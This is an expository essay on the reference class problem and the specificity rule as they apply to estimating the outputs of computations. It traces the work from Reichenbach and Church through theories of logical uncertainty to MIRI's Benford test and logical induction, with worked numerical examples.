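# Choosing the Most Specific Evidence When the Most Specific Evidence Is the Computation Itself

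## When the most specific description is the whole calculation

A reference class is a set of cases whose frequencies a reasoner uses to judge one case in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a man who wants to know his chance of living to 80. He belongs to the class of men, the class of non-smokers, and the class of non-smoking men. A different share of each class reaches 80, so his answer depends on which class he picks.

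The specificity rule, under which evidence about a narrower class overrides evidence about a wider one, determines part of his choice. Non-smoking men are a subset of men, so their survival rate replaces the rate for men in general. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted the same rule for reasoning from rough generalisations. Suppose birds typically fly and penguins typically do not. A system that learns that Tweety is a penguin should conclude that Tweety does not fly, even though Tweety is also a bird. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, count this preference among the least controversial requirements on such systems.

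### Reichenbach's rule

The standard form of the rule comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In *Probability and Induction*, Reichenbach (1938) considered whether a doctor should assess a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis by the death rate among men of forty or among people with tuberculosis. He combined the two classes: "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics." A cautious doctor also takes an X-ray and uses the death rate for patients with similar films. The doctor can ignore subdivisions that leave the rate unchanged, such as those based on the first letter of the patient's name.

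Reichenbach justified the rule by counting successful predictions. If an event happens in half the cases in a class, someone who always bets on it wins 50 percent of the time. Suppose the class divides into two equal parts, and the event happens in a quarter of the cases in one part and three quarters in the other. Someone who bets against the event in the first part and for it in the second wins 75 percent of the time. In general, if an event has frequency p, the better of always betting for it and always betting against it wins with frequency max(p, 1 − p). This function is convex, so its average over the parts of a class is never below its value for the whole class. Splitting a class therefore never lowers the long-run success rate of a bettor who knows the true frequencies.

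Reichenbach noted that, on the classical view of causality, the probability converges to 1 or 0 as the reference classes narrow, while quantum mechanics sets a limit short of certainty. He thought the difference mattered little in practice, because people have to stop at a class far from the limit.

A shortage of data usually stops them. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, describe a life insurer that wants to estimate the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. The insurer can look up past customers of similar age, weight and health. If it looks only for people identical to Alice in every way, it finds none and has no death rate to use. The problem starts well before the class is empty. Bacchus and colleagues imagine someone who knows that between 70 and 80 percent of birds chirp, and that between 0 and 99 percent of magpies do. Magpies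 are the narrower class, but the range for them is so wide that it is nearly useless.

For this reason, later statements of the rule add a condition on quality. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (Thorn, 2019) reports wide acceptance of a version that selects the most specific class with a warranted and fairly precise frequency. *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013) treats specificity and having more data as separate reasons to prefer one statistical inference to another.

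Data can also be missing where classes overlap. Roth and Tolbert retell a puzzle in which 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them pay. The crowd includes ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. The puzzle is whether Alfred, the only person in both groups, paid. The payment rate is 1 percent for the whole crowd, 90 percent for the Scouts and 67 percent for the Canadians. Neither of the two smaller groups contains the other, and nobody has data for the class containing only Alfred. Roth and Tolbert present this as a case in which the evidence supports several competing answers.

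With these numbers, however, it supports only one. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people if the groups didn't overlap. Only ten people paid, so at least one payer belongs to both groups. Alfred is the only person in both, so he paid. The apparent lack of data was an unfinished calculation, since the reasoner already had all the figures needed to work this out.

### Why the brake fails for a program

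Every question about the output of a known program on a known input is of this kind. The code and the input together fix the answer, and the reasoner has both. The narrowest class is "this program on this input", or, for a neural network, "this network on this input". It has one member, so the share of its members with any given property is exactly 0 or exactly 1. (A program that draws random numbers fits the same description once those numbers count as part of its input.)

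A coin tossed exactly once has a relative frequency of heads of 0 or 1, whatever its bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this "problem of the single case" among the objections to equating probability with frequency. The objection works because the coin has a bias distinct from the result of its one toss. A deterministic program on a fixed input has no such bias, only an output to predict, so a frequency of 0 or 1 is the correct answer.

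The larger difference is in how a reasoner learns that frequency. Alice's insurer would have to wait a year, and by then the prediction would be useless. With a program, one run gives the frequency, so the reasoner doesn't have to wait for events or collect records of similar cases. Statistics for the one-member class are then as reliable as statistics can be, because they cover the whole class. Reichenbach's condition therefore no longer stops the narrowing before it reaches that class.

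So a reasoner who follows the rule strictly runs the program and reads the result. The rule is trivial if the run takes little computation, since it amounts to advice to compute the answer, and impossible to follow if the run takes more computation than the reasoner can do.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes in its *Research update* a coin whose probability of heads, p, somebody picks at random between 0 and 1 before tossing it. An observer who knows only this procedure gives heads a probability of 1/2, one who knows p gives it p, and one who has seen the toss gives it 0 or 1. These observers differ in what they have seen, whereas two people with the same code and the same input can differ only in how much they have calculated. Any probability they give strictly between 0 and 1 therefore reflects their own limits. *A Mike's-Eye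 View of ARC's Research* explains probability this way, as the best guess of a smart gambler with bounded computing power, who might put 50 percent on the trillionth digit of pi being even.

### One input, or all of them

Exact computation means running the program on the given input, or on every input when the question is about an average. Running it on every input takes far more computation.

Exact computation for a single input takes one run. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with a small Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple operations on bits such as AND and XOR. Evaluating the circuit on the three-bit input 1, 1, 0 means performing each operation once, in order, and the last one yields 0. A neural network is a much larger calculation of the same general type, and one run is one pass through its layers, which takes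 little compute for most networks.

Some programs require too much computation to run even once. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, ask how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N when N is one billion. A short program could find the exact count by testing a trillion consecutive integers, but each integer has more than 400 million digits, so running the program is impractical. The count is much easier to estimate. Roughly one in a billion integers of this size is prime, so the interval should contain about 1,000 primes, and Christiano and colleagues are quite confident that the true count lies between 500 and 2,000.

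Averages become impractical to compute much sooner. A program that takes n input bits has 2^n possible inputs, so finding the exact share that lead to a given output takes 2^n runs. The three-bit circuit needs eight runs, two of which return 1, so the average is 2/8. Each further bit doubles the number of runs. Thirty bits need about a billion, which is still manageable for a small circuit. In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues also consider SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, on 256-bit inputs. A computer can evaluate it on one input in a tiny fraction of a second, but computing the exact distribution of its outputs would take about 10^77 evaluations. Asking how often a neural network behaves in some way across all its possible inputs is the same kind of problem, and those inputs usually have far more than 256 bits.

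Narrowing works slightly differently for an average. The reasoner divides the inputs into classes, estimates the frequency within each class, and weights the estimates by class size. Finer divisions are more specific. In the finest division, each class contains a single input and has a frequency of 0 or 1, so taking the weighted average is again the exact computation.

### Twenty digits

A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that turns a set of arguments about a quantity into a best guess. The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues uses a small sum to illustrate how such an estimator should behave, and the example shows the whole path from a default guess to the exact answer. The sum adds twenty digits, which are the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120.

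Without calculating any of the roots, a reasoner can treat each digit as a member of the broad class of sixth digits of square roots. There is no reason to expect one digit more than another, so each digit from 0 to 9 gets a probability of one tenth, and the average is 4.5. The default estimate for the sum of the 20 digits is 20 × 4.5 = 90.

Next the reasoner looks at the square root of 101. Since 10.049875² is less than 101 and 10.049876² is more, the sixth digit is 5. The other nineteen digits keep their default of 4.5, so the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Looser information also narrows the class. Someone who had shown only that the root lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879 would know that the digit is 5, 6, 7 or 8, which average 6.5, and would estimate 92. The sixth digit for 102 is 4, which brings the estimate to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. Once the reasoner has computed all twenty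 digits, the sum is exactly 78.

| Digits computed | Their sum | Default for the rest | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 | +12 |
| 1 | 5 | 85.5 | 90.5 | +12.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 90 | +12 |
| 7 | 19 | 58.5 | 77.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 37 | 45 | 82 | +4 |
| 16 | 72 | 18 | 90 | +12 |
| 19 | 77 | 4.5 | 81.5 | +3.5 |
| 20 | 78 | 0 | 78 | 0 |

Every row describes the same sum more specifically than the row above it, and the last row is the calculation itself. No earlier row marks a natural place to stop. The estimate doesn't improve steadily either. After seven digits it happens to be off by half a point, and after sixteen it is back at 90, as far from the truth as it was at the start. Narrower classes are better on average. If the uncomputed digits behave like independent random ones, the typical error (the standard deviation) with m digits left is the square root of 8.25 × m.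 It falls from about 12.8 at the start to 9.1 after ten digits, so half the work removes less than a third of the typical error. With one digit left, it is about 2.9.

Computing all twenty roots here takes almost no work, so a sensible person would do it. Computing every case isn't feasible for the primes near e^N or the outputs of SHA-256, and the reasoner has a compute budget, which is the number of steps or operations available before answering. The reasoner must then decide where to stop narrowing under a given budget and which description is best among those the budget allows, rather than simply use the narrowest class.

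Narrowness alone cannot determine which description to use. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of Eric, a patient with jaundice. About 80 percent of jaundice patients have hepatitis, so 80 percent seems a fair estimate for Eric. But Eric also belongs to a narrower class, made up of him and all the jaundice patients without hepatitis. The statistics for that class are excellent, and they put his chance of hepatitis near zero. We can construct a similar class for a program by combining many inputs known to return 0 with the input in question. Nearly every member then returns 0, which suggests an output of 0 whatever the program actually does with the new input. The classes therefore need some further restriction. One option, which Roth and Tolbert favour, is to admit only classes that somebody can identify with bounded data and computation.

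Descriptions that take similar effort to work out can differ greatly in how much they reveal about the answer. For example, the puzzle above could ask for the first digit after the decimal point instead of the sixth. The twenty roots climb from about 10.05 to about 10.95 in steps of slightly less than 0.05, so their first digits run 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, up to 9, 9, and add up to 90. Noticing this spacing gives the whole sum for about the same effort as computing a single root, which would give only one of the twenty digits.

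## Probabilities for facts that could be calculated, 1940 to 2012

Mathematicians first limited reference classes by computation while trying to define a random sequence. In 1919 Richard von Mises published what *Roots of Randomness* describes as the first axiomatisation of probability theory. Its basic object was the "collective", an endless series of trials such as coin tosses. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) gives two conditions that the tosses of a possibly biased coin must meet to form a collective. The share of heads must approach a limit as the tosses continue, and it must approach the same limit in any infinite subsequence chosen by a selection rule, which decides whether to include each toss without looking at how that toss lands.

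A selection rule, such as "every seventh toss" or "every toss that follows four tails in a row", picks out a narrower reference class from all the tosses. Von Mises required the frequency of heads in a collective to be the same in all of these classes, so the specificity rule never changes the estimate. Church, in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, traces this condition to the familiar failure of betting systems. A player who always bets on heads after four tails does no better in the long run than one who bets at random.

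### Which rules count

Von Mises didn't say exactly which procedures count as selection rules. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church explained what goes wrong if every mathematical function counts. Church wrote heads as 1 and tails as 0 and gave the rule, before each toss, a number that encodes all the earlier tosses. The length of the number gives the position of the next toss. For every sequence, some function returns the sequence's own term at each position. That function selects all the heads and nothing else, even though the coming toss is not part of its input. So no sequence whose limiting frequency of heads is other than 0 or 1 can pass the test. Several earlier authors, including Reichenbach, had made the same objection.

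The function, like the class that contains only Alice, exists but doesn't help somebody who can't find it. Church made this point about roulette. A player cannot use a system that corresponds to a function "known to exist but not given by explicit definition", and even a definition is useless without a way to calculate the values. He therefore allowed only effectively calculable rules, which a computer program could carry out with unlimited time and memory. Sequences that pass this test exist, since a fair coin tossed forever produces one with probability 1.

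Arthur Copeland and Reichenbach had tried a tighter restriction, which in effect tests a sequence only at regularly spaced positions. Some very predictable sequences pass such tests. One is 123456789101112..., which David Champernowne studied in the 1930s and which is made by writing out the whole numbers in order.

Church's own restriction has the opposite fault for anybody interested in mathematical facts, because it allows selection rules that calculate the sequence itself. Sevens make up about a tenth of the digits of pi that people have calculated. The rule "calculate the nth digit of pi, and select position n if the digit is 7" selects only sevens, so their frequency in the selected subsequence is 1. Church's restriction allows this rule because a program can carry it out using only n as input, without being given any digits of the sequence. Any sequence that a program can generate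 fails in the same way, because the program also provides a selection rule. Church remarked that no such sequence can be random in his sense.

He also suggested a weaker test that admits only primitive recursive rules. These are roughly the rules that a program can carry out if it fixes how many times each loop will run before the loop starts. A more powerful program can construct a sequence that defeats every such rule, so a calculable sequence may still count as random if the rules that test it are weaker than the program that generates it. Pi fails even the weaker test, because a program of the restricted kind can calculate its digits.

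The limit for pi, then, has to be on resources. A selection rule limited to a thousand steps cannot calculate the trillionth digit by any known method, and a reasoner with the same limit can sensibly give each possible value a probability of one tenth. Researchers worked out a theory of time-limited selection rules only between 2014 and 2016. Before then, philosophers and statisticians asked instead what probabilities a person may hold about a fact that they could calculate but haven't.

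### Logical omniscience

In the standard theory of probability, every logical truth has probability 1, every logical falsehood has probability 0, and no statement can be more probable than something that follows from it. A reasoner who meets these requirements has to know every consequence of what they know, which philosophers call logical omniscience. For example, the trillionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so the correct digit must have probability 1 and the other nine must have probability 0. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can assign these probabilities only by luck.

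Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives a smaller example. A student who has just learned to test formulas with truth tables, which list every combination of true and false for a formula's parts, is given Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p). Its table has four rows. Because the formula is a logical truth, the theory requires the student to be certain of it before writing anything down. It seems more reasonable to become surer row by row. A student who gives each unchecked row a 90 percent chance of coming out true, and treats the rows as independent, starts out 66 percent confident that the formula is a logical truth and rises to 73, 81, 90 and finally 100 percent as each row is checked.

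The Dutch book argument nevertheless supports the demand for omniscience. It treats a probability as a willingness to bet. Suppose the digit is 7 and a reasoner gives that a probability of 0.1. The reasoner should then be willing to sell, for 0.11, a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is 7. The buyer gains 0.89. Because the digits of pi could not have been different, the reasoner has agreed to a bet that loses in every logically possible world.

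Giving a false mathematical statement a probability of one half also causes trouble. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* considers a bet on whether the googolth digit of pi is odd. Either "the digit is odd" or "the digit is even" is false, and in classical logic anything follows from a false mathematical statement, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. A bettor who gives the false statement a probability of one half, and accepts everything that follows from it, should value the bet at 500 million dollars or more. Any theory that allows uncertainty about mathematics therefore has to limit which consequences the reasoner draws.

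### Savage's digit and Hacking's possible worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, who had done much to establish the theory of personal probability, raised the problem in 1967. He observed that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could make "allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would lead to paradox. As the theory stood, reasoners had to take into account everything that followed from what they knew, so only new facts about the world, not further thinking, could change their probabilities.

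Ian Hacking replied to Savage's passage in the same year in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, which Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin later reprinted in a collection. The Dutch book argument condemns a set of bets that loses in every possible world, so its force depends on which worlds count as possible. Hacking changed the theory to count every world that is possible as far as the bettor can tell, including some that are logically impossible.

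Pettigrew defends this choice by arguing that shorter lists fail. If only the actual world were on the list, every losing bet would be irrational, which confuses being rational with being right. A list of all the worlds that are in fact possible is still too short, because people can lack the evidence to exclude the others. Logically impossible worlds belong on the list for a similar reason. Someone who has not reasoned for long enough may not have excluded a world with finitely many primes, and choosing badly because they took that world into account is a limitation rather than a failure of reason. It is irrational to choose an option when another is better in every world the person has not excluded.

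For the digit of pi, this gives ten worlds, one for each digit, and assigning each a probability of 0.1 is coherent. The reasoner may ignore any consequence they haven't yet drawn. When their reasoning excludes a world, they revise their probabilities as they would after an observation. For example, a proof that the digit is odd excludes five worlds and raises the probability of each of the others to 0.2. The billion-dollar argument also fails, because the bettor can consider a world with the wrong parity without accepting everything that classical logic derives from it.

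This account never requires anyone to think, which is its weakness. A person who has not compared two of their beliefs has not excluded the worlds in which both are true, so they may keep both, even if a few seconds' thought would reveal a contradiction. Pettigrew adds the missing requirement using a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which compares the value of deciding with and without further information. On this view, logical ignorance is a fault when removing it would have been worth the effort. Thinking takes no effort for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, so the old demand for omniscience still applies to it.

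### Good's chess player

In a 1977 paper on computer chess, Good named probabilities that change through thought alone "dynamic probabilities." Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so the position on the board already settles whether White wins with best play on both sides. Standard probability theory therefore gives a forced win for White a probability of 0 or 1. But a player might put White's chances at 60 percent after a glance, then raise them to 90 percent after noticing a strong knight move, even though nothing on the board has changed.

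Good treated such judgements as legitimate probabilities and asked how far a player, or a program, should go on analysing. More search helps most where it is likely to change the evaluation, for example halfway through an exchange of pieces. In a quiet position it usually confirms what the player already thought. The reasoner may therefore ignore lines of play that are unlikely to be worth the effort of examining, and revises its judgement whenever the analysis turns something up. Unlike Hacking, Good allowed for the time and effort that thinking takes. He used the term "rationality of type II" for the general policy of maximising expected utility after making this allowance.

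### A limited stock of sentences

In 2004, the philosopher Haim Gaifman instead limited the reasoner's language to a finite stock of sentences. A proof counts only if every line of it belongs to the stock, and probabilities have to respect only the logical relations that such proofs establish. When the stock grows and a new proof becomes available, the reasoner has to revise the probabilities.

The probability that 8,051 is prime depends heavily on the stock of facts used. About one in nine whole numbers around that size is prime, so if the stock contains nothing more specific, the probability is about 11 percent. Adding the facts that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 8,051 raises it to about 42 percent, and adding the same fact about 7 raises it to about 49 percent. Adding the equation 8,051 = 90² − 7² lowers it to zero, because the right-hand side equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

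The results of the first four divisions were true and relevant, but each moved the estimate further in the wrong direction. Someone who kept dividing by primes in order would reach 83 on the twenty-third attempt, while someone looking for a difference of two squares would start with 90, the first whole number above the square root, and finish at once. Gaifman's framework describes what each reasoner should believe given their stock of sentences, but it leaves open which sentences are worth adding next.

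### Degrees of incoherence

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane returned to Savage's problem in 2012. They kept the ordinary standard of coherence, accepted that people fall short of it, and proposed measuring by how much. A reasoner's degree of incoherence is based on how much money an opponent could be sure of taking from them, relative to the size of the bets.

Suppose we measure incoherence by the sure loss per unit of stake. A reasoner who gives each possible digit a probability of 0.1 will sell a ticket on the correct digit for 0.1 and pay out 1, losing 0.9. Once they know whether the digit is odd or even, the price rises to 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.8. After the full calculation, the loss is zero. The reasoner may therefore leave a calculation undone and remain somewhat incoherent, but has a reason to revise whenever further work would reduce the loss.

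However, this yardstick can give a careless reasoner a better score than a careful one. Suppose someone gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.2, so that the total is 2. An opponent who knows nothing about pi can exploit this mistake by selling them all ten tickets for 2 and paying back 1. Yet the largest sure loss that an opponent who knows the digit can impose is only 0.8 per unit of stake, which is less than for a careful reasoner who gives each digit 0.1. Other ways of scaling the loss give different comparisons, but the general difficulty is that a single score mixes errors that simple addition would reveal with ignorance that only a long calculation could remove. Hacking's longer list of worlds separates the two, since the ten tickets lose money whichever digit is correct.

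### What the next calculation is worth

Good's proposal comes closest of these to a rule for when to stop computing. Under it, the reasoner should continue only while the expected gain outweighs the effort involved. The gain depends on what the reasoner will do with the answer.

Suppose a game pays 1 for correctly naming a remote digit of pi. A guess made without any calculation wins 0.1 on average. Knowing whether the digit is odd or even leaves five candidates, which raises the average to 0.2, and knowing the digit raises it to 1. Learning the parity is therefore worth at most 0.1 to someone who knows nothing about the digit. Learning the digit is worth at most 0.9 to that person, and at most 0.8 to someone who already knows the parity.

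A second game pays 1 for correctly answering whether the digit is a 7. The default answer is "no", which is right nine times in ten. "No" is certain to be right if the digit is even, and is still right four times in five if it is odd. The average payoff is still 0.9, so learning the parity does not raise the expected payoff in this game.

| What the reasoner calculates | Naming the digit: value | Highest price from the default | "Is it a 7?": value | Highest price from the default |
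|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | – | 0.9 | – |
| Parity | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Exact digit | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

Parity describes the digit more specifically in both games, but in the second it never changes the answer. Good's 1967 theorem shows that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it only if the information might change what the person does. The theorem assumes that the reasoner's current probabilities equal the average of those they expect to hold after learning the information. A reasoner who has calculated nothing about the digit meets this condition in both games.

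Applying the rule one step at a time can go wrong. Suppose that in the first game calculating the parity reduces the payoff by 0.05 and calculating the exact digit reduces it by 0.83, whether or not the reasoner already knows the parity. Calculating the parity looks worthwhile, and it leaves a net value of 0.15. The exact digit would now add only 0.8 for a further reduction of 0.83, so the reasoner stops. Calculating the exact digit straight away would have left 0.17. The reasoner can also make the more serious error of never starting. The first half of a long calculation of pi may reveal nothing about the digit at the end, so a reasoner who looks only at the next step sees a loss and no gain, even though the whole calculation might add 0.9 and subtract only 0.3. The rule has to compare complete plans of calculation, and there may be very many of those.

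### Deciding how to decide

Comparing plans also takes computation, and so does deciding how carefully to compare them. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin points out that people do stop at some level in daily life, and that the problem is to explain why stopping there is rational.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes an agent who can take 100 dollars or choose a second option that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and 200 dollars if it isn't. Only about one number in 1,150 of that length is prime, so without further information the second option is worth nearly 200 dollars. A primality test would change the agent's choice only if the number were prime, in which case the agent would gain 100 dollars. The test is therefore worth about 9 cents, and the agent should skip it if it costs 50 cents.

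However, the agent could first divide the number by every prime below 1,000, which finds a factor about 92 percent of the time. If it finds none, the chance that the number is prime rises to about 1 percent, and the full test becomes worth about 1.07 dollars, which is more than its price. The preliminary check can't directly change the choice between the two options, but it is worth about 5 cents because it shows whether to pay for the full test. Most people would need more than 5 cents' worth of effort to calculate that value.

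Lipman also lists the options of approximating the function, buying a book of algorithms and learning a new programming language. Each brings its own uncertainty, and so new options for reducing it. An economist modelling such an agent can apparently either assume a rule of behaviour, which looks arbitrary, or assume that the agent picks the best procedure, which gives the agent perfect rationality in choosing procedures when the model was meant to avoid assuming perfect rationality.

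Lipman's solution is to look for a complete set of options. The construction starts with the actions, adds every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about them, then adds every way of reducing the uncertainty about those additions, and so on. Lipman proves that this process reaches a set to which the next round adds nothing, although it may have to continue beyond an ordinary infinite series of rounds. The economist carries out the construction, and the agent only picks the option that seems best to them from the completed set.

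This answers the charge that limited rationality is incoherent, and with it Savage's worry about paradox, but it gives a reasoner much less practical help. Lipman allows the agent's perceptions to be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate", so an agent who wrongly believes a calculation is hopeless will skip it and still count as having chosen the best perceived option.

A reasoner can limit the loss from the regress without resolving it. In the digit game no amount of thinking can gain more than 0.9, so the reasoner can set aside, say, 0.01 for deciding whether to calculate, and act when that runs out. The decision may still be bad, but the reasoner loses at most 0.01 by deliberating. Somebody who faces many similar decisions can also work out a good stopping rule once and reuse it. If working out the rule uses up 50 and the rule saves 0.01 on each decision, the savings make up for the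 50 after 5,000 decisions. A chess programmer does this by tuning a search rule on thousands of games. The tuning is worthwhile only if later positions resemble the earlier ones in the respects that matter, so the programmer has to choose a reference class for the decisions themselves.

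## Logical uncertainty research, 2014 to 2016

Church put no time limit on his selection rules, so a rule could calculate the digits of pi and pick out the sevens. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the theory of AI alignment, and their collaborators added a time limit. They wanted a program that gives sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to work out whether they are true.

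Several earlier proposals described programs whose probabilities become logically consistent if the programs run for ever. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* that this barely constrains a program's early guesses. The probability approaches 1 for a provable statement and 0 for a refutable one, whatever the program guessed along the way. Someone who has to answer at once and knows that 25 percent of similar questions have turned out true should give a probability near 0.25.

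### The Benford test

In many collections of numbers, more begin with a 1 than with any other digit. Under Benford's law, the share that begin with the digit d is log10(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1 percent for a 1 and 4.6 percent for a 9. The powers of 3 provably follow this law, and six of the first twenty begin with a 1.

The Benford test uses powers of 3 that grow extremely fast. The nth number is 3↑ⁿ3, in a notation where one arrow means exponentiation and each further arrow means repeating the previous operation. The first number is 3³ = 27, and the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion 3s. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that the only reasonable quick approach is to treat it as an ordinary power of 3 and assign a probability of 30.1 percent to its first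 digit being 1.

The test gives a program the number of a sentence in a list of all the sentences of set theory, and the program has to return a probability within a time limit. It passes if its probabilities for "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1" approach log10(2), about 0.30103, as n grows. Even if the time limit is very generous, the numbers eventually become too large for the program to compute their first digits in time. A program could pass with log10(2) built in, so the interesting case is a program that has to find the value itself.

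An answer of 30.1 percent can match the overall frequency and still not be the best one. The ordinary powers of 3 also begin with a 1 about 30.1 percent of the time, but from 3⁹ to 3²¹ every power with an odd exponent does and none with an even exponent does. 3ⁿ begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of n × log10(3) is less than log10(2). A computer can check this quickly even when n has thousands of digits, so a good reasoner would run the check and give probabilities close to 0 or 1. For 3↑³3, the same check needs more decimal places of log10(3) than anyone could ever calculate. The figure of 30.1 percent is right for the fast-growing sequence only if no quick calculation does better on some part of it, which Garrabrant and colleagues assume.

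### Irreducible patterns

"Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" formalises the assumption by defining an irreducible pattern with probability p. This is an infinite set of sentences, each provable or refutable, in which no quick program can find a subset whose share of true sentences differs noticeably from p. A program must also be able to recognise the pattern's members within the time limit.

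To make "noticeably" exact, take any selecting program that is K bits long and decides within the time limit whether to accept each sentence. Let r be the share of true sentences among the first m that it accepts. The pattern is irreducible if a single constant c exists such that, for every selecting program and every m of at least 3,

|r − p| < c × K × √(log log m) / √m.

The right-hand side is an allowance for luck that shrinks as the cases accumulate and grows in proportion to the length of the program. The table uses natural logarithms.

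| Cases selected (m) | Allowance if c × K = 1 | Allowance if c × K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.124 | 1.24 (no restriction) |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.149 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.016 |

Long programs need a larger allowance because they can store answers. A program that contains a list of 100 true sentences and accepts only those selects a class in which every sentence is true. But the program needs hundreds of bits to hold the list, so the class does not count against the pattern. The contrived class for Eric, made up of him and all the jaundice patients without hepatitis, is the same type of list.

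*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, proves that if a biased coin decided each sentence, the sentences would form an irreducible pattern with probability 1. Some long programs will match the coin by luck, because the number of possible programs roughly doubles with each extra bit of length. But for a large enough c, the chance that a given program exceeds its allowance falls faster with length than the number of programs rises.

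The definition amounts to a specificity rule limited to classes whose members a program can recognise in time. A narrower class can override a wider one if it meets this condition and its frequency differs by more than the allowance. Inside an irreducible pattern, no class does both, so the reasoner can stop narrowing and answer p. The class containing only the sentence in question still has a frequency of 0 or 1, but the definition excludes it because it has fewer than three members.

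### Searching for the class

Garrabrant and colleagues then set a harder test, which requires a program to approach p on every irreducible pattern without help in finding the patterns. They gave an algorithm that passes this test, which they describe as a search for a reference class.

To judge sentence number N, the algorithm tries the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each candidate, it treats every short program that accepts the sentence as a possible objection. It then looks for the best defence, which is the short program that also accepts the sentence and has the lowest score. The score is the larger of two numbers. The first is the length of the defending program. The second is the gap between the candidate and the frequency of true sentences among the earlier ones that both programs accept and a proof search has already settled, divided by the allowance for the objecting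 program. The algorithm returns the candidate that does best against its worst objection.

Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability 0.3. The program that recognises the pattern can defend 0.3 against every objection, because the definition keeps every gap within a fixed number of allowances. The same program is a decisive objection to 0.4. In the table's first column, a gap of 0.1 is about 7 allowances after 10,000 settled cases and about 62 after a million. Because this number keeps growing, no program of fixed length can defend 0.4 indefinitely, and the algorithm's answers move towards 0.3.

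The search is far too slow for practical use. Its running time exceeds the original limit by a factor of more than N⁴, which is a trillion for the thousandth sentence. It also never checks whether its probabilities for related sentences are consistent. The 2015 version left open whether any program can pass the general test and also settle on probabilities that obey the ordinary laws.

### Why one overall score goes wrong

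*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant 2015) describes an earlier attempt based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The time-limited version samples programs at random, favouring short ones, until it finds one that quickly reproduces all the known answers, then uses that program to predict the next answer. The method looks promising because a program that used the Benford frequency would do better on the Benford sentences than one that did not.

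The trouble comes from scoring each program on its complete record. Suppose a function f takes only the values 0 and 1. Calculating f(n) takes 2ⁿ steps, and to anyone with less time the values look like tosses of a coin that gives 1 a third of the time. A sequence has the value f(n) at each even position n. At each odd position 2k + 1, its value is 1 if f(2k + 1) and f(10ᵏ) differ and 0 if they agree. Two such tosses differ with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so a predictor with N² steps for position N should assign a 1 probability 4/9 at odd positions and 1/3 at even ones.

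By position 10ᵏ the predictor has time to calculate f(2k + 1) but not f(10ᵏ). Suppose f(2k + 1) is 0. The entries at positions 2k + 1 and 10ᵏ must then be equal, so a program that guesses them differently must get one wrong. A program is more likely to get both right if it copies its earlier guess than if it guesses separately, choosing 1 with probability 4/9 at the first position and 1/3 at the second. If both entries are 0, copying gets both right 56 percent of the time, against 37 percent for separate guesses. If both are 1, copying succeeds 44 percent of the time, against 15 percent. The surviving programs therefore copy, and the prediction at position 10ᵏ becomes 4/9 when it should be 1/3.

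The earlier guess contained no information about f(10ᵏ), so agreeing with it does not help predict that entry. It would be better to revise the old guess, but the method does not allow this. In the comments on the post, Garrabrant acknowledges that he has no proof that the method fails the original Benford test, only an argument that it fails on a specially chosen set of sentences. A later post in the series, *Asymptotic logical uncertainty iterated resource bounded Solomonoff induction*, proposes combining only probabilities that the predictor calculated with equal resources, and leaves open how well this works. The reference-class algorithm avoids the problem by checking the frequency separately in each class.

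### A market in mathematical sentences

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) instead treated probabilities as prices. A ticket on a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. The reasoner publishes new prices every day and has to buy and sell at them, while a slow proof search adds to a list of theorems. By day n, the search might have found every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

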